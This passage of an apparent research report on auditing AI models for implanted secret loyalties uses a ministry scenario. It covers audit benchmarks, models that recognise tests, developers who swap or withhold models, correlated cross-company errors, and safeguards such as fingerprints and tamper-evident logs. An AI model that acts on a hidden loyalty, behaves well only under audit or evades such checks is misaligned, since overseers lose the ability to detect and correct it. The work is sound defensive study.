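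This method suits cases where a contractor corrupts both models while adapting them for the ministry. The ministry could get the original models directly from the developer and see what the contractor's training had changed. If someone at the developer had put the loyalty into the base model, it would be in both the original and adapted versions, so comparing them would not reveal it.

### How well the tools work in a full investigation

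Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare these methods on many models. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and each trained not to confess it. One behaviour, labelled "Secret Loyalty", is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questions each model with the help of one extra tool, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. This standard is generous, because a ministry could not act on ten competing accusations.

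The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which raised this to 58%, was a black-box tool in which a second AI wrote many opening passages and the suspect model continued them without the usual chat format. On some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. When the models had also been trained by a stronger method to conceal the behaviour, the investigator did slightly worse with the white-box tools than with chat alone, partly because it followed false leads in their output.

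These averages cover all 14 behaviours, most of which have nothing to do with loyalty. The researchers also used some of the "Secret Loyalty" models while designing their tools, so results on those models may overstate how well the tools work. The "Contextual Optimism" behaviour is closer to the ministry's problem than its name suggests, because models with it give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped to find this behaviour. The investigator found it in 29 of 32 attempts when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

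An auditor could ask the reviewer to write the orders it expects to receive. If many of them came from the deputy minister and concerned his rivals, she would know to test the reviewer for loyalty to him next. But he does give orders in the ministry, so his name alone would be little evidence of a secret loyalty.

Newer work trains models to report on themselves. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents an add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. The AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on, against 53% with the next-best method and 44% with the best white-box method. The lead may now be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool. They retrained some of their models after finding an error in the training data, which may explain the higher figure. *WaXup* (2026) trains a similar ability and tests it on a set of smaller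 AuditBench models, including some with hidden geopolitical loyalties. Each model answers the same 50 questions about itself, and another AI checks whether the answers identify the hidden behaviour.

So the evidence does not show that white-box audits are generally better than black-box ones. *Telling FIBS* also describes the results of direct comparisons between probes and black-box monitors as mixed. Work on auditing for secret loyalties in particular is at an early stage. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page about the two researchers' mentoring at the research training programme MATS, lists both white-box and black-box audits among projects for new researchers.

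### What a dishonest developer could withhold

All these results assume that auditors examine the model people will actually use. If the controller works for the developer, he may be able to decide what the auditors see.

| Method | What the auditors need | How a dishonest developer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and test orders | A way to send messages to the model | Let them question a clean copy |
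| Forced openings and raw text | Control over the exact input | Offer only the ordinary chat interface |
| Linear probes | Activations and labelled examples | Refuse access, citing security or trade secrets |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations and an autoencoder made for that model | Refuse access, or supply misleading labels |
| Comparison with an earlier version | The weights of both versions | Supply an "earlier" version that already has the loyalty |
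| Self-report add-ons | The weights, to attach the add-on | Refuse access to the weights |
| Data monitoring | All the training data | Leave out the examples that taught the loyalty |

Open-weight models remove some of these obstacles, because the ministry can download the weights and have its own auditors inspect them. It still won't have the training data unless the developer publishes that too. If the developer of a closed model refuses to share the weights, that should worry the ministry, though honest developers also have reasons to keep their weights private.

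The developer could also swap the model after the audit. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that leading AI companies audited their models but could not reliably prevent such swaps. It called this purely an information security problem, because better auditing techniques cannot help if the audited model is not the one in use. Some of these deceptions would be difficult for ordinary employees. For example, faking an earlier version of a large model takes computing power and other people's time, and someone may ask what the work is for.

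### How many tests would a full search take?

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular beneficiary could test every plausible one. Lamerton and Roger propose listing the possible beneficiaries and activation conditions, testing each combination in about 20 conversations, and comparing the results.

Suppose the list has 25 names, such as heads of state, senior officials and the chief executives of AI companies, and the auditor can think of 20 conditions. She needs

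25 × 20 × 20 = 10,000

test conversations for one model. If she adds everyone with enough access to a developer's training systems to implant a loyalty, she might have 2,000 names, which makes

2,000 × 20 × 20 = 800,000.

The ministry has two models, so it would need twice as many.

Whether such a brute-force search is feasible depends on who is paying. Lamerton and Roger call it computationally prohibitive even for a moderately broad list. If a conversation cost one dollar, which is only a guess, searching both models would cost $20,000 with the short list and $1.6 million with the long one. A ministry could afford the first, and a national government that relied on these models to restrain its officials could afford the second.

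Errors may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The short list has 500 combinations of name and condition. If a model with no secret loyalty gives a suspicious result in 1% of them, the auditor has about five false leads to follow up. The long list has 40,000 combinations and would give about 400. The auditor could also test the right combination and fail to detect the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data with a smaller share of loyal examples. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, it triggered the loyalty in three of 20 conversations with one of these models and never with the other two.

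Auditors can at least test for loyalty to named beneficiaries, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a "tractable defensive foothold". But the list of names is short only if auditors know which people to consider. A national security agency's list of 25 names would probably not include a deputy interior minister. The ministry's own list would include the deputy minister, and it might also be short, because only a few dozen people can give the executor orders that matter. But a list limited to those people would omit foreign intelligence services and people at the contractor, and a model could be loyal to one of them instead.

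The controller could make almost any condition the trigger, such as an emergency order, the last month before an election, a file number or an odd turn of phrase. Auditors might detect a broad loyalty without the exact condition, but for a task as narrow as the reviewer's, guessing file numbers is hopeless. The auditors would do better to identify the legal powers that someone would need to seize control, such as freezing accounts, detaining people or postponing a vote, and test how the reviewer treats those orders from each person on the list. That would catch a loyalty tied to the person or the type of order, but not one triggered by a file number.

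### Can defenders study the attacker's method?

Defenders might also copy the attack. If they have as much skill and computing power as the controller, they can implant loyalties in their own models, study the traces this leaves, and look for the same traces in the ministry's models. They can't do this for accidental misalignment, because no one followed a procedure to produce it. The controller also has to check that his work succeeded, so some test that reveals the loyalty must exist, even if it is only typing a secret phrase and seeing how the model responds.

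The results so far make this advantage look smaller. In 2vane's project, the probe did not transfer between beneficiaries even though the method was known. In AuditBench, tools that worked on models trained one way often failed on models trained another way to have the same hidden behaviours. Defenders who copy the wrong method may therefore build a detector that misses the real loyalty, and a clean result would reassure them without good reason.

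The controller can also study the auditors' methods. Forethought worries that attackers could practise against these methods until a secretly loyal model passes, and suggests that companies may have to keep some details of their audits from most of their staff. It also suggests experiments in which defenders have time and computing power to examine a model after the attacker has finished with it. It leaves open whether white-box methods can reliably find a password-activated loyalty without the password.

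For now, copying the attack is most useful after an arrest or a leak, because investigators otherwise have to guess how the loyalty was implanted. If they recovered the training files for a corrupted executor, they could reproduce the process and learn what to look for in the reviewer.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell an audit from real work can behave well until the audit is over. Lamerton and Roger's instructions to Petri listed three activation conditions. The user had to show extreme tendencies and want to take real action that would help the politician, and there had to be evidence that the situation was real, not a researcher's test. The loyalty was therefore designed to stay inactive when the situation looked like a test.

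It is unclear whether these models recognised tests. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of prepared conversations and in 40% to 50% of Petri's, even when Petri had full information. Lamerton and Roger attribute this drop to the narrowness of the trained behaviour, which is a simpler explanation than the models recognising Petri's conversations as tests. Researchers have built other models that do behave differently when a conversation looks to them like an evaluation.

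A broad loyalty would make the problem worse. Banerjee and Aarne think the most severe long-term threat is models that scheme without a fixed trigger, because scheming is hard to detect. They do not think current models are aware or intelligent enough to scheme for an attacker, but they expect this may change soon.

The reviewer may not need much intelligence to spot a test. Real orders carry file numbers, court references and the writing habits of particular officials, while an auditor's invented order may name a party that doesn't exist. The ministry could build more realistic tests by changing the official, the party or the date in old orders from its archive. It could mix these into the reviewer's normal queue, provided that an approved test order could not reach a bank. The tests could still miss a loyalty that activates only in the month before an election, unless the ministry also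 falsified the date everywhere the model could check it.

### What two clean audits say about the pair

Suppose there is a 1% chance that both models are loyal to the deputy minister, as in the earlier example of a shared cause, and that an audit of a loyal model detects the loyalty half the time. If the two audits miss things independently, a loyal pair passes both a quarter of the time, so two clean results reduce the chance from 1% to about 0.25%. But if both loyalties depend on the same unusual condition, an auditor who doesn't think to test it on the executor won't test it on the reviewer either. Two clean results then reduce the chance only to about 0.5%, the same as one clean result. Having different teams audit the two models with different methods would bring the figure closer to 0.25%.

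A shared hidden principal can also help the auditors. If they find that the executor favours the deputy minister, they know whose name to test on the reviewer. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-prompt tests produced no detections until the auditor had this information.

Separate audits cannot rule out a loyalty that depends on the two models working together. The executor might put a particular phrase in the summary of every order that benefits the deputy minister, and the reviewer might approve any file containing it. An auditor examining the executor would see the phrase as a harmless habit of style. An auditor examining the reviewer would write her own test files, which would not contain the phrase. Both models could pass honestly conducted tests, and the loyalty would show only when the reviewer received the executor's files.

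## Does a reviewer from another developer restore the check?

A reviewer built by another company would read the same files as the in-house reviewer, but the executor's special phrase would not affect it. It would judge the freeze on the law and the facts, and the ministry would then have two conflicting opinions. Nobody would need to know beforehand about the phrase or whom it serves. The only requirement is that the controller cannot compromise the outside reviewer.

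### Why two companies' models should not share a loyalty

If an engineer at one company has made its models loyal to the deputy minister, that is no reason to expect another company's models to favour him too. Accidental misalignment, however, could be similar across companies because they all face the same difficulties in training. A government that suspects one company's model of such a loyalty could therefore give the same work to models from two or three other companies and investigate any differences in their results.

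This argument has two exceptions. First, one actor may reach every developer. A state could recruit people at several companies, and a contractor who adapts both reviewers for the ministry would not need to recruit anyone. Corrupting a second model may take very little data. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, with side effects small enough for testers to miss. Getting access to the second company is probably harder. Planted text might make that access unnecessary, since Draganov and colleagues got a preference to pass from one company's model to another's.

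The second exception is that one developer may be so far ahead that no other company's model can check its work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that would get a question wrong also marks the right answer wrong. An outdated outside reviewer might likewise object to so many sound orders that officials stopped listening to it.

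How much a lead matters depends on the order being reviewed. An old model can still look up whether a court has released the opposition's accounts. It would have more trouble recognizing a plan that the executor had split into fifty harmless-looking instructions to different agencies.

### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

Nobody seems to have measured whether secret loyalties are independent across companies, but several studies have measured whether mistakes are.

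Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that ignores the agreement to be expected from two accurate models. They started from an existing formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so we expect them to agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed the expected agreement by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity score of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to each option. A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models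 would.

Researchers compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that the more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. They also used nine models as judges of free-text answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The ministry could avoid some of this bias by having the outside reviewer judge the order before showing it the in-house opinion.

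Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but accurate models from different companies also tended to share mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A ministry could run the same test on its two reviewers. Such a close match would suggest a common origin that the suppliers had not mentioned.

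Models make similar errors partly because some questions have wrong answers that almost all models tend to choose. To adjust for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the models outside a given pair to estimate how likely each wrong answer is to be chosen, then measures how much more often the pair agrees than those estimates predict.

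The most relevant results concern law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With only three wrong options, some of this would happen by chance, and a few of the hardest questions were unfair because they relied on a document the models had not seen. The models' answers also grouped by ability instead of by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Administrative law, which would cover much of the ministry's work, was one of the two areas where the models did worst.

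Other results are less discouraging. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems and found that their failures correlated at about 0.38 to 0.65. The models failed on many of the same problems, but each also solved some that another got wrong.

Correlation limits what the ministry can gain by adding reviewers. If the errors of n models have an average correlation r, a standard formula says that they are worth about

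n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that were estimating rough quantities, which makes 30 estimates worth about 1.65 independent ones. However many models join, the total can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for AI judges whose errors are positively correlated. If legal errors behave like this, ten reviewers who all approve an order provide hardly more evidence than two.

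### The same problem with human programmers

Engineers ran into shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority when the versions disagree. The method relies on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

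In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 test cases, and then all 27 ran on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs had failed independently.

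Many of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If one point is the corner of an angle, they do when the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The same could happen to two legal reviewers that have both passed the ministry's tests.

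Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems from several companies. Of the 48 programs that passed the first tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three.

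*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting gave less than half the benefit expected if the programs failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single model. This is compatible with the result of Ron and colleagues because they compared their votes with the average program, not the best one. Programs written by different models failed together less often than programs written by the same model, but changing the prompting strategy made almost no difference. A ministry that runs one model twice and tells the second copy to be a strict lawyer should therefore not expect an independent second opinion.

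### A shared mistake is not a shared loyalty

These studies matter less for the deputy minister's plan than they may seem to. Suppose an honest reviewer approves 4% of unlawful orders. If two honest reviewers make unrelated mistakes, both approve only 0.16% of such orders. With correlations like those in the ORCA results, the figure rises to 1.6–2.7%, so shared mistakes remove most of the benefit of a second honest reviewer.

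But if the in-house reviewer is loyal to the deputy minister, it approves all his unlawful orders. The outside reviewer still mistakenly approves 4% of them, so adding it reduces his success rate from 100% to 4%. This is true no matter how closely its errors would have correlated with those of an honest in-house model.

The 4% is an average over orders that nobody has tailored to the outside reviewer. The deputy minister can try different wordings until one works. If each attempt had a separate 4% chance, 20 attempts would give him a 56% chance of at least one approval. The true figure would probably be lower, because wordings of the same order tend to succeed or fail together. Repeated attempts leave a record at the outside reviewer, but if models from different companies accept the same bad arguments, he can practise on a publicly available model and submit only the wording that worked.

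Both reviewers may also depend on the same file. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, points out that however many models are used, they still judge the software against a specification that none of them wrote or can question. In the ministry, the executor writes the file, so the outside reviewer also needs its own access to court records.

The same work calls a supplier's name weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base model. It recommends measuring the correlation between models, and doing so again after every update. This would help the ministry find a hidden common origin but would not rule out a shared loyalty, since one contractor could add the same narrow loyalty to two models that otherwise had little in common.

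### How a second compiler exposes a corrupted one

Computer security has an older example of using one supplier's product to check another's for tampering. The example involves compilers, which are programs that turn the source code people write into files a computer can run. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they use the old version to build the new one.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. He changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he added a second change that made the compiler put both changes into every new version of itself that it compiled. He could then delete them from the source code, and every later version would still have them. The loyalty in Forethought's scenario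 passes between generations of AI in much the same way.

Wheeler described a method of detecting this attack in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) and developed it further in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have been built by compiling its own source code. The investigator compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, which produces a new version of the suspect compiler. The new compiler's file will not match the suspect's, because the two compilers used to build them produce different machine code, but it should behave as the source code specifies.

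The investigator then uses this new version to compile the same source code and compares the resulting file with the suspect compiler, bit by bit. If the source accurately describes the suspect, the two files should be identical. If the suspect contains Thompson's changes, the files will differ, because the unrelated compiler had no instruction to insert those changes.

The second compiler can be slow, and it can even have malicious features, as long as none of them affects this one task. Wheeler explains that an organisation shouldn't use the second compiler for everything, because an attacker would then have to corrupt only that one. If one compiler is used to check the other, he has to corrupt both. For the same reason, a ministry shouldn't replace its in-house reviewer with the outside one. Wheeler adds that the second compiler could be kept secret, which would make it very hard for an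 attacker to prepare. A ministry could do something similar by choosing the outside reviewer for each order at random from several.

Wheeler concluded that Knight and Leveson's result does not defeat his method, because two compilers may share an ordinary bug but are extremely unlikely to share a self-copying attack by accident. Similarly, two companies' models are unlikely to both develop a preference for the same obscure deputy minister by accident. A shared preference for a famous president could more easily arise by accident, because both models may have been trained on a lot of text that praises him.

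Wheeler's comparison works only if a compiler produces the same file every time it gets the same input, and training a language model probably isn't that reproducible. He found that even ordinary software often can't be rebuilt exactly, because many organisations don't record everything they would need to do so. Training a large model involves random choices and calculations spread over thousands of chips, where small differences in rounding can add up. A second developer that trained on the same data would almost certainly get different weights, and the difference would not be evidence of tampering. Repeating the training would also cost about as much as it did the first time.

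Exact reproduction would also prove less for a model than for a compiler. Wheeler's method shows only that an executable matches its source code, so somebody still has to read that code. For a model, that would mean reading the training data, where harmful examples can be hard to spot. The ministry therefore has to compare two reviewers' decisions, which sometimes differ even when neither has a secret loyalty.

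### Testing two reviewers together

Auditors can make that comparison with an experiment. For illustration, suppose they write 100 plainly unlawful orders, such as orders to freeze accounts that a court has just released. They make two copies of each order, identical except that one benefits the deputy minister, whom they suspect, and the other benefits a rival official with the same rank and legal powers. Both reviewers judge all 200 orders.

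The in-house reviewer approves 18 of the 100 orders that benefit the deputy minister and 4 of the 100 that benefit his rival. The outside reviewer approves 4 from each set. If the in-house reviewer treated the two men alike, a gap this large would arise by chance well under 1% of the time, so its decisions almost certainly depend on who benefits.

Most of the evidence comes from the in-house reviewer's two results. The outside reviewer helps show whether a difference between the orders themselves could explain those results. If the auditors had overlooked a statute that gives the deputy minister a power his rival lacks, an honest reviewer would also approve more of his orders. The outside reviewer's equal results for the two officials make that unlikely.

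| In-house approvals (deputy minister / rival) | Outside approvals (deputy minister / rival) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 / 4 | 4 / 4 | The in-house reviewer favours the deputy minister |
| 18 / 18 | 4 / 4 | The in-house reviewer is more lenient, or worse at law, whoever benefits |
| 18 / 4 | 18 / 4 | Both favour him, or the two men's legal powers really differ |
| 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | Neither favours him, or the test did not activate the loyalty |

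Even the first row does not prove that anyone implanted a loyalty, because an open instruction to report to the deputy minister might have a similar effect. Auditors should read the instructions given to both models before they accuse anyone.

The last row is the most worrying. If the test orders don't meet the activation condition, the in-house reviewer will judge them as an honest model would, and the outside reviewer will agree. The auditors can't distinguish this result from that of two honest reviewers, however many such orders they add.

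The outside reviewer can still help with such a loyalty if it also judges real orders, because a real order from the deputy minister will meet the condition if he wants his reviewer to approve it. But honest reviewers also disagree. Suppose the ministry issues 20,000 orders a year, the two reviewers disagree honestly about 3% of them, and five are unlawful orders that only the in-house reviewer approves. Somebody then has to read about 600 disagreements to find the five. Even without suspecting the deputy minister, the staff can narrow the search by looking only at orders that freeze accounts or detain people. If there are 300 of those, they have about 14 disagreements to read, including the five unlawful orders.

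### How many approvals should an order need?

A ministry with several reviewers also needs a rule for when they disagree. The table compares four rules. It assumes that each honest reviewer wrongly blocks 2% of lawful orders and wrongly approves 4% of unlawful ones, that their mistakes are independent, and that a loyal reviewer approves every unlawful order from the deputy minister.

| Rule | Lawful orders wrongly blocked (all honest) | Unlawful orders approved, all honest | One reviewer loyal to him | Two loyal to him |
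|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2% | 4% | 100% | – |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 4.0% | 0.16% | 4% | 100% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 5.9% | 0.006% | 0.16% | 4% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 0.12% | 0.47% | 7.8% | 100% |

The 5.9% is 1 − 0.98³, the chance that at least one of three honest reviewers objects to a lawful order. Requiring only two approvals out of three nearly eliminates these mistakes, but it lets two reviewers loyal to the deputy minister outvote the honest one every time. Even if only one reviewer is loyal to him, an unlawful order gets through when at least one of the two honest reviewers mistakenly approves it. This happens with 7.8% of his unlawful orders, more than if the ministry had relied on a single honest reviewer.

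If the three honest reviewers always made the same mistakes, requiring all three to approve would wrongly block only 2% of lawful orders, but it would let through 4% of unlawful ones instead of 0.006%.

The Colombian results show a similar trade-off. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which supports letting a single objection stop an order. But all 15 were right on only 31%, so a ministry that required that many models to agree would face disputes on most questions. Some of the 15 were weak, and three strong models would disagree less often.

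Requiring every reviewer to approve also gives each one a veto. If one is secretly loyal to a foreign state, it could block police orders that the state dislikes and give a plausible legal reason each time. If only two of three reviewers had to approve, it could not block an order alone. The ministry would also have to decide what to do when one supplier's service is down, because a rule that ignores missing votes would let the deputy minister get an order approved by having an opposing reviewer switched off.

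The ministry could require all three approvals only for the powers that someone would need to seize control. If it issues 300 such orders a year and nearly all are lawful, honest reviewers would wrongly block about 18, few enough for a human lawyer to read. Applying the rule to all 20,000 orders would produce nearly 1,200 wrongful blocks. Even with only 18, someone would have to decide whether each block was a mistake, and the deputy minister would have good reason to try to influence who that is.

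## How can institutions keep one controller from reaching both models?

Any voting rule depends on the reviewers staying separate. If the deputy minister can pick the lawyer who settles the reviewers' disagreements, or the contractor who updates them all, he doesn't need to win a vote. The ministry can make this harder for him at each stage of a model's life, starting with the records of how its suppliers made the two models.

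### Records of where each model came from

The ministry could require each supplier to name the base model, the sources of the training data, the people who adapted the model, the AI systems that helped build it and the lawyers who graded its answers. Somebody then has to compare the two lists, because neither alone would show that the executor and the reviewer had the same contractor.

A supplier's list can be accurate when written but wrong a month later. Forethought therefore recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program called a hash function computes from the file holding the model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the string, and with a good hash function, nobody can practically construct an altered file that produces the original string. The company keeps the string in several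 safe places, and people with access to the weights regularly recompute it and check that it matches.

Fingerprints would expose the administrator who replaces both models in one night, as long as he can't also edit the stored fingerprints. They don't help against an engineer or executive who implants the loyalty before the company takes the fingerprints. Legitimate updates also change a model's fingerprint. If the ministry's staff accept a new fingerprint whenever someone tells them there has been an update, the administrator can pass off a replaced model as an updated one. And when the developer runs the models on its own computers, the ministry can't compute the fingerprints and has to trust the developer's.

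A more detailed record would help guard against secret loyalties implanted by the developer's own staff. Forethought wants auditors to see the training code, the code that generated the training data, and the change history of both, because implanting a loyalty may take unusual techniques that are easier to spot in these records. An engineer could falsify the history, but colleagues who worked on the same code may have their own copies.

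### Changes that need two people

If one person can change a model alone, records can reveal the change only after he has made it. Forethought recommends that several people review all the code used in development and that different human teams control different stages, even once AI systems can do all the work. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues want developers to adopt "zero-trust governance" for access to training, including executives' access. A zero-trust system checks every request for access, whatever the person's rank and even if they are already inside the network.

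The rules for choosing approvers matter a good deal when there are two models to protect. Suppose twelve people at the ministry can approve updates, and three of them secretly work for the deputy minister. If the person who submits an update picks the two approvers, two accomplices are enough to change both models. If the system draws the approvers at random, both are accomplices in 3 of the 66 possible pairs, or 4.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one honest colleague sees the update. If the ministry also bars anyone who approves changes to one model from approving changes to the other, the deputy minister needs four accomplices to corrupt both, one more than he has. He could still try to corrupt the reviewer alone, which may be enough if the executor relies on its approvals.

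An honest approver may still fail to recognise a bad update. She may be looking at ten thousand legal opinions, each of which a lawyer could defend. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also warns that an attacker can split poisoned data between early and late training so that each part looks harmless by itself. Dividing the work among teams could make the attack harder to notice, because no team would see both parts. At least one group should therefore be able to inspect the whole process but not change it.

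Requiring two signatures for every change would also slow down ordinary research. Forethought points out that technical staff frequently retrain models, and that any such run could produce a model that ignores its original rules. It suggests requiring more signatures and a deeper review for projects that use more computing power. That makes sense for broad loyalties, but implanting a narrow loyalty in a reviewer might take very little computing power. It may be better to require strict approval when a model goes into service, because a corrupted reviewer that an engineer trains on his own has no effect until the ministry starts sending it orders to review.

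### Reading the instructions that people give to AI researchers

A controller who uses an AI research system still has to tell it, probably in ordinary language, whom the models should favour. Such instructions contain far less text to check than the code the system produces. A developer could have another AI system screen all instructions to the research system, with people reading the ones it flags. The developer would then be monitoring its staff more closely than its AI systems, which the staff may resent.

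The developer can't simply ban requests for secretly loyal models, since Lamerton and Roger had to build some to test audits. Forethought suggests allowing work that has both good and bad uses, but logging it and later comparing it with the requester's official duties. Training a model to favour a fictional king would fit an auditor's job, but a colleague who adapts models for the ministry would have to explain why he wanted one. The research system could also refuse such requests until several people have signed off.

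Screening would mainly catch an executive or engineer who uses the company's own research system and cannot alter the logs or choose who reads them. It would miss someone who does the training by hand or runs an open-weight model on other computers. A careful controller could also ask for harmless-looking pieces in separate requests and combine them himself. If he can corrupt two models, he may also be able to corrupt the one that screens his instructions. That is a reason to follow Kwon and colleagues' advice to get monitoring tools from an independent source.

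### Auditors who do not answer to the trainers

A plot inside the developer is easiest when the people who train the models and the people who test them have the same boss. Forethought would prefer that outside auditors have full access. If a company refuses, Forethought suggests a compromise where an internal team audits with full access and outsiders audit with less. The internal team should then report to the company's board, because an auditor whose bonus depends on the chief executive may hesitate to investigate him.

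Forethought also recommends a realistic exercise in which a team tries to get past all of a company's defences and insert a secret loyalty. A government could adapt this by asking the team to make copies of both the executor and the reviewer favour an invented official, using only the access that a contractor or administrator really has. The exercise would show how many people the team had to deceive or recruit, and which of them noticed. If one administrator's password was enough to change both copies, the government would know to fix that first, even if its auditors could not detect the loyalty afterwards.

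Giving this work to a single national auditor would create a new single point of capture, though governments may be tempted to do it because few people have the skills. A corrupt auditor with only read access could not implant loyalties in the models, but it could pass a pair that someone else had corrupted, and every ministry would trust its certificate. It would also know the most about how to avoid detection.

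Hiring several auditing firms would reduce this danger if they were assigned to models at random and no firm audited both models in a pair. The firms should also use different tools, because hiring several would add little if they all ran their audits with the executor's base model. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues advise governments to get evaluation tools from sources independent of the systems being evaluated.

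### Two suppliers and two custodians

Buying the reviewer from another company stops an insider at the first company from reaching both models, unless the two companies share data, staff or a base model. Forethought's discussion of military AI adds a less obvious exception. Even if a country buys autonomous weapons from several manufacturers, one AI project could subvert all of them if every manufacturer uses its systems for design. Forethought therefore proposes using systems from several AI projects for the design work too. For the same reason, the ministry should ask which AI systems wrote the training code and generated the training data for each model.

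Buying the two models from separate suppliers does not stop the deputy minister if his own staff install both. The models also need separate custody, with different people controlling each model's computers, passwords and right to install new versions. The ministry could run the executor, for example, while a court service or a parliamentary audit office ran the reviewer. The deputy minister's administrators could still alter the executor, but they would need accomplices in the other institution to reach the reviewer. This is probably the best protection against him and his contractor. It would do much less against a foreign state that can recruit people in both institutions, or against text that someone planted in public training data before either institution bought its model.

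A private company that supplies the reviewer might gain a veto over the government. The company could make the reviewer block policies it dislikes, or threaten to switch the reviewer off during a contract dispute. Forethought wants contracts to let both companies and governments veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments, so that each can restrain the other. But refusing to supply a dangerous system is very different from having a say in thousands of daily orders, which an elected government has good reason to reject.

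The reviewer's custodian could limit the company's power by holding a copy of the approved version that the company cannot change or switch off remotely. A human lawyer would decide appeals against the reviewer's blocks. The company could still refuse to supply the next version, so the government would need a second supplier ready to take over. These safeguards cost more than buying one product, which gives officials who want to save money a reasonable argument for merging the two contracts.

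Someone should also be able to stop both models if they go wrong. For autonomous weapons, Forethought proposes a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on a neural network behaving as expected. The banks could similarly run an ordinary program that rejects every instruction from the executor once a court revokes its credentials. A secretly loyal executor could not persuade the program to make an exception, but a controller who gained access to it could block legitimate orders.

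### Logs that the operator cannot alter

Once the models are working, the ministry needs a record that its own administrators cannot secretly rewrite. Each new log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If an administrator deletes entry 412, which records the deputy minister's order, entry 413 still contains the deleted entry's hash, and anyone who checks the chain will find a break. The administrator could hide the break by rewriting entry 413 and everything after it, so the system also sends the latest hash to a court every hour. The rewritten chain would not match the hashes the court already holds.

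This stops an administrator from hiding an order later, unless he acts within the hour, but the entries can still be false. A loyal executor can write a threat assessment itself and record it as received from someone else. The banks and the court registry should therefore keep their own records, which investigators can compare with the ministry's.

Institutions can also review the logs later, which Forethought recommends because some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions. For example, five generous readings of an emergency law may each look reasonable, but a reviewer with the whole year's logs can see that all five helped the same person.

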